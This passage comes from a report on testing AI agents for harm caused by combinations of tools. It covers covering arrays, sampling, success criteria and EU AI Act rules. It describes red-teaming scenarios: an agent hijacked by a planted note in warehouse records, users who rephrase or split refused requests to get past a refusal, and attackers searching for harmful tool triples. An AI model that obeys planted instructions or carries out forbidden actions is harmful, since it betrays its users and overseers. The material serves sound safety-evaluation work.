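Researchers can save runs by testing suspicious pairs more heavily than the rest. Suppose a scanner flags 60 of the 435 pairs. The researchers test all 60, plus a random 75 of the other 375, and find harm in 12 of the flagged pairs and one of the others. Each pair in the random sample stands for five, so the estimate for the catalogue is 12 + 5 = 17 harmful pairs, or 3.9%. Dividing the 13 harmful pairs by the 135 tested would give 9.6%, which is too high because nearly half the tested pairs were chosen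 for being suspicious. The estimate of 17 is still rough, since three hits in the random sample instead of one would have raised it to 27.

One harmless test with all 30 tools doesn't clear every smaller combination. In Spera's framework, any smaller set taken from a safe set of capabilities is also safe, because removing a capability never lets an agent reach anything new. But that result concerns what an agent could reach, and a test shows only what the agent did. A model may overlook the two tools it needs among 30 and find them easily in a list of five. The smaller set may also lack a review tool whose warnings had been restraining the model. If the test with all 30 tools does lead to harm, researchers can remove tools one at a time to find a smaller set that still produces it.

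### Covering arrays

Software testers have a similar problem, because a program with many settings has far more combinations than anyone can test. One solution is a covering array, which LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* defines as a mathematical object that includes every combination of t settings at least once. The number t is the array's strength. Three tools that can each be on or off have eight combinations, but four runs are enough for strength 2:

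| Run | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

For any two tools, the four runs include both off, both on, and each on without the other. No run has all three tools on, so the array would miss any harm that needs all three.

The number of runs saved grows quickly with the number of tools. For 30 tools, eight runs are enough. One run has no tools on, and each tool is on in four of the other seven. There are 35 ways to choose four runs from seven, so each tool can have a different set. Any two of these sets must overlap, so every pair of tools is on together at least once. Because no two sets are the same, each tool in a pair is also on at least once without the other.

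Whether testing pairs of factors is enough depends on how many factors usually combine to cause a failure. NIST, the US government's standards institute, reports that one or two factors caused most failures in the software it studied, and that progressively fewer failures involved three or more. In one web server, according to LogiGear Magazine, a single value caused about 40% of the failures, two values together caused another 30%, and three or fewer accounted for almost 90%. NIST's *Combinatorial testing* reports that no failure involving more than six factors has been found. As NIST points out, testing only pairs is therefore not enough, but several studies found that testing all combinations of four to six factors detected every fault that exhaustive testing did.

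This evidence comes from faults in ordinary programs, and even there a presentation hosted by NASA (2012) called for more empirical work. The evidence is a reasonable starting point for agents, since Spera's minimal example needs only two capabilities, but nobody seems to have shown that harm from agents' tools follows the same pattern. Testing all combinations of t factors also gives strong assurance only when no fault needs more than t, and it can still miss timing problems, according to a tutorial from SBA Research (2019).

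### Why the guarantee is weaker for agents

*Overview of Covering Arrays*, from the statistical software maker JMP, describes an array as detecting a faulty combination when every test that contains it fails. A program with a consistent bug may fail every such test, but an agent often doesn't. If a pair of tools leads to harm in 30% of attempts, a single run misses the harm 70% of the time, and it takes nine runs for at least a 95% chance of seeing it. If the rate is 5%, it takes 59 runs.

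A model that causes no harm in many attempts may still do so at a low rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had no harmful results in 750 attempts with both skills. If all the attempts were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. If the five attempts at each case always turned out alike, the test effectively had only 150 attempts, and the true rate could be as high as about 2%. At that rate, a user who tried 35 different cases would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

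An array also covers the tools available to the agent, which may not be the ones it uses. In the eight-run design, each run with tools has about 17 of them, which form 136 pairs. If the agent completes the task with only two tools, the run tests one pair, even though all 136 count as covered. Researchers should therefore check the record of tool calls and retest any important pair that no agent used.

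The order in which tools are called adds another gap. In the warehouse, the agent has to find the star before it paints the box, and calling the tools in reverse order achieves nothing. Counting each order separately turns the 435 pairs into 870. A tester can control which tools are switched on, but the model chooses which to call first, so a run tests only the order the model used. Researchers could force a particular order by releasing the tools in stages, although having to wait for a tool slightly changes the agent's task.

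The most serious weakness of a covering array is that it may miss opportunities for deliberate misuse. It is efficient because most accidental faults involve few factors, but a person who intends harm looks for the exceptions. If exactly one of the 4,060 triples allows some serious harm, a random sample of 406 triples has a 90% chance of missing it, while an attacker who reads the tools' descriptions might find it almost immediately.

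An evaluation should estimate how common harmful combinations of tools are and also search for the most harmful one. A random or weighted sample can provide the estimate. For the search, a team of testers, or a strong model working for them in a sandbox, should choose combinations freely within a fixed budget. The researchers should publish the most harmful result they found and how much searching it took. They should report this separately from the estimate, because averaging the two kinds of result would obscure both how common harmful combinations are and how harmful the worst one is.

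### What counts as success for the attack

A test that scores only a model's text can overstate the risk if the model describes a harmful plan that would fail, or understate it if the model expresses doubts about a plan and then carries it out. SCR-Bench avoids both errors by counting only changes in the sandbox.

In SafeToolBench, models judged the risk of planned tool calls, but no tool ran. GPT-4o wrote the plans, and people corrected about 5% of them. Xia and colleagues had a good reason to test judgment in advance, because a real money transfer may be impossible to reverse. But a text-based score doesn't show whether the models would have made such plans themselves, or whether the plans would have worked. The requests for several applications used only 2.3 on average, so they provide little evidence about longer combinations.

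An evaluation should count the harmful result as a success however the agent produces it. The capability-flow test requires both skills to work on the same target, which excludes coincidences, but an agent with only a code-running tool would score zero even if it caused the same damage. In the warehouse, the test should check only whether the starred box has been painted.

Researchers should also record whether the agent began the task and whether it finished. An agent that always refuses and one that always tries but fails would both have a 0% completion rate, but the second may become dangerous with a better model.

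A matching legitimate task helps to tell these cases apart. An evaluator could ask the agent to find the starred box for a stock check and then paint a different one. If the agent can't do that either, it caused no harm because it lacked the ability. Legitimate tasks also show how much useful work a restriction prevents, since an agent that blocks every call causes no harm but does no work. The Microsoft policy experiment calculated how many tool combinations its rules would block, but an organisation would also want to know how many of its employees' ordinary tasks still succeeded.

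### Deliberate misuse, hijacking and accidents

The same two tools can paint the starred box in three kinds of test:

- For deliberate misuse, the user asks the agent to paint the starred box, knowing that the rules forbid it.
- For hijacking, the user asks for a count of the boxes, and a note in the warehouse's records tells the agent to paint the starred one.
- For an accident, the user asks the agent to paint every box on a list and doesn't realise that the starred box is on it.

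Researchers should publish separate failure rates for dishonest users and planted notes. An agent might refuse a dishonest user in 95% of attempts but obey a planted note in 60%. Averaging the two failure rates, 5% and 60%, gives 32.5%, which is not an accurate measure of either risk. Metasploit's history is relevant only to the risk from dishonest users.

The test for deliberate misuse should let the user persist, because a real user can rephrase a refused request, split it into parts or supply information that a tool would otherwise have found. In the warehouse, a further test should give the agent the starred box's number and only tool B, to show whether tool A does more than save a search.

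### Cost and skill

A success rate can hide what a second tool contributes. With tool B alone, an agent can be certain of painting the starred box by painting all 100 boxes. With both tools, it needs two calls. If the researchers allow 100 calls, the agent succeeds every time either way, so the interaction effect is zero. If they allow only ten, it succeeds 10% of the time with B alone and every time with both, so the effect is 90 points. Because the result depends on the call limit, researchers should test several limits and record the calls, time and money that each success takes.

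Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run on AISI's practice network, but one did so at lower cost. Cost is also relevant to the claim that a common interface lets the same attackers attempt more attacks. An evaluation can't test that claim by measuring only the success rate at a single generous budget.

To measure how much the user's skill matters, researchers need to test people as well as agents. They could randomly assign beginners and specialists to the different tool groups, give everyone the same harmless stand-in for an attack, and record who succeeds and how often each person has to correct the agent. Suppose that beginners' success rises from 5% with no added tools to 45% with both, while specialists' rises from 80% to 85%. The tools would then mainly be widening access, as Corman's law suggests. If specialists gained most, the tools would be strengthening people who were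 already capable. Testing an agent alone can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't show how results vary with the user's skill.

### Retesting after a change

Test results for a set of tools become incomplete when somebody adds another tool. Adding one to a set of 30 creates 30 new pairs and 435 new triples. Researchers can keep the old results and test only the new combinations, starting with those that give the agent access to private data or money, or a way to send information out. They also need to retest when a developer changes an existing tool's description or permissions, even if its name stays the same.

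A new model requires more testing, because it can change the result for every combination. A laboratory can't assume that a newer model will be as cautious as the older one, as GPT-5.5's results in SCR-Bench showed. A fixed set of tasks, repeated for every release, would at least reveal large changes. Researchers should keep some tasks private and replace others regularly, in case developers train their models on the published ones.

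### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. The criteria for deciding whether a model poses this risk include "the tools it has access to", according to Recital 111 of the Act. In its FAQ, the European Commission says that tool use can be decisive under point (e) of Annex XIII, although it calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

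Annex XIII lists criteria for classifying models but doesn't prescribe a test. The other criteria, in SpringLex's copy, *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), include the number of a model's parameters, the size of its training data and the computation used to train it. A count of tools would be easy to add, but it would be a poor measure because one code-running tool can replace many others.

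More detailed requirements appear in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies may sign this voluntary code as a way to show that they comply with the Act. Several of its provisions concern tools:

| Provision | What signatories must do | What they need not do |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 3.2, on tools | Test the model as they expect customers to use it, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access" | Test the same tasks with fewer tools |
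| Appendix 3.2, on misuse | "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" | Compare ready-made tools with a code-running tool |
| Appendix 1.3.3 | Consider "access to tools (including other AI models/systems)" as a possible source of risk | Check particular combinations |
| Measure 7.6 | Update their risk report if a change such as "access to additional tools" materially undermines its conclusions | Retest after every new tool |

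"Scaffolding" here means the program around the model, and "elicitation" means bringing out the model's full abilities. Together, the two requirements in Appendix 3.2 should stop a company from testing a model without tools and then selling it with them.

The chapter does not require a company to test tools separately and then together, or to calculate an interaction effect. It does allow for combined causes, because it defines a source of systemic risk as a factor that can give rise to it "alone or in combination with other factors". Its examples of sound method also include "controlling for confounding variables" and varying parts of an evaluation. A signatory could follow these examples by comparing sets of tools, or by varying only the prompts and safeguards. If it compares tool sets, Measure 7.3 requires it to describe how the scores differ across model versions and test settings in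 its report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies.

The omission is partly reasonable. To decide whether a model is safe to release, a company mainly needs to know the worst it can do with everything an attacker would have, and a well-run test with the full set of tools measures this directly. The company needs separate tests to learn which tool to restrict, or whether removing one would help. Without them, it might withdraw a useful tool that a capable model could quickly replace.

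The code deals better with cost and skill. Its description of cyber risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", and its list of possible evaluation methods includes studies of how much AI helps people. But it doesn't require companies to report deliberate misuse separately from hijacking, or to publish how many legitimate tasks still succeed once safeguards are in place.

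A larger gap is that this chapter of the code applies to companies that provide the most capable models, not to the systems others build with them. An employer that connects 30 tools to such a model has no duties under the code, although other parts of the AI Act may apply to it. The model's provider has to consider the uses it plans and the known uses of similar models, but it can't know every combination of tools its customers will install.

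The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that the AI Office has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August. The office could use such requests to ask for results with different sets of tools, even though the code doesn't require companies to produce them.

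### What laboratories report

Laboratories describe many of their tests in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) used Appendix 3.2 of the code as the standard for comparing what eight companies had disclosed about their efforts to bring out their models' full abilities. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's R1, which newer models have since surpassed.

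The comparison covers tools, scaffolding, computing time, further training and prompts. For example, it notes hacking tests with flexible limits on the amount of text a model could process, and tests on biological and other weapons that gave a model five attempts. These details matter because a model that runs out of time or gets only one attempt may seem safer than it is. But as with the code, a laboratory can meet this standard by giving a model excellent tools and publishing one high score, without showing how much of the score came from the tools.

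Laboratories could fill much of this gap at modest cost because they already run their most important tests with a full set of tools. They could repeat a sample of those tasks with no added tools, with only a code-running tool, and with selected tools removed to measure how much the catalogue contributes. If they also published the success rate, cost and number of refusals for each setup, outsiders could calculate the differences and see whether they shrink as models improve.
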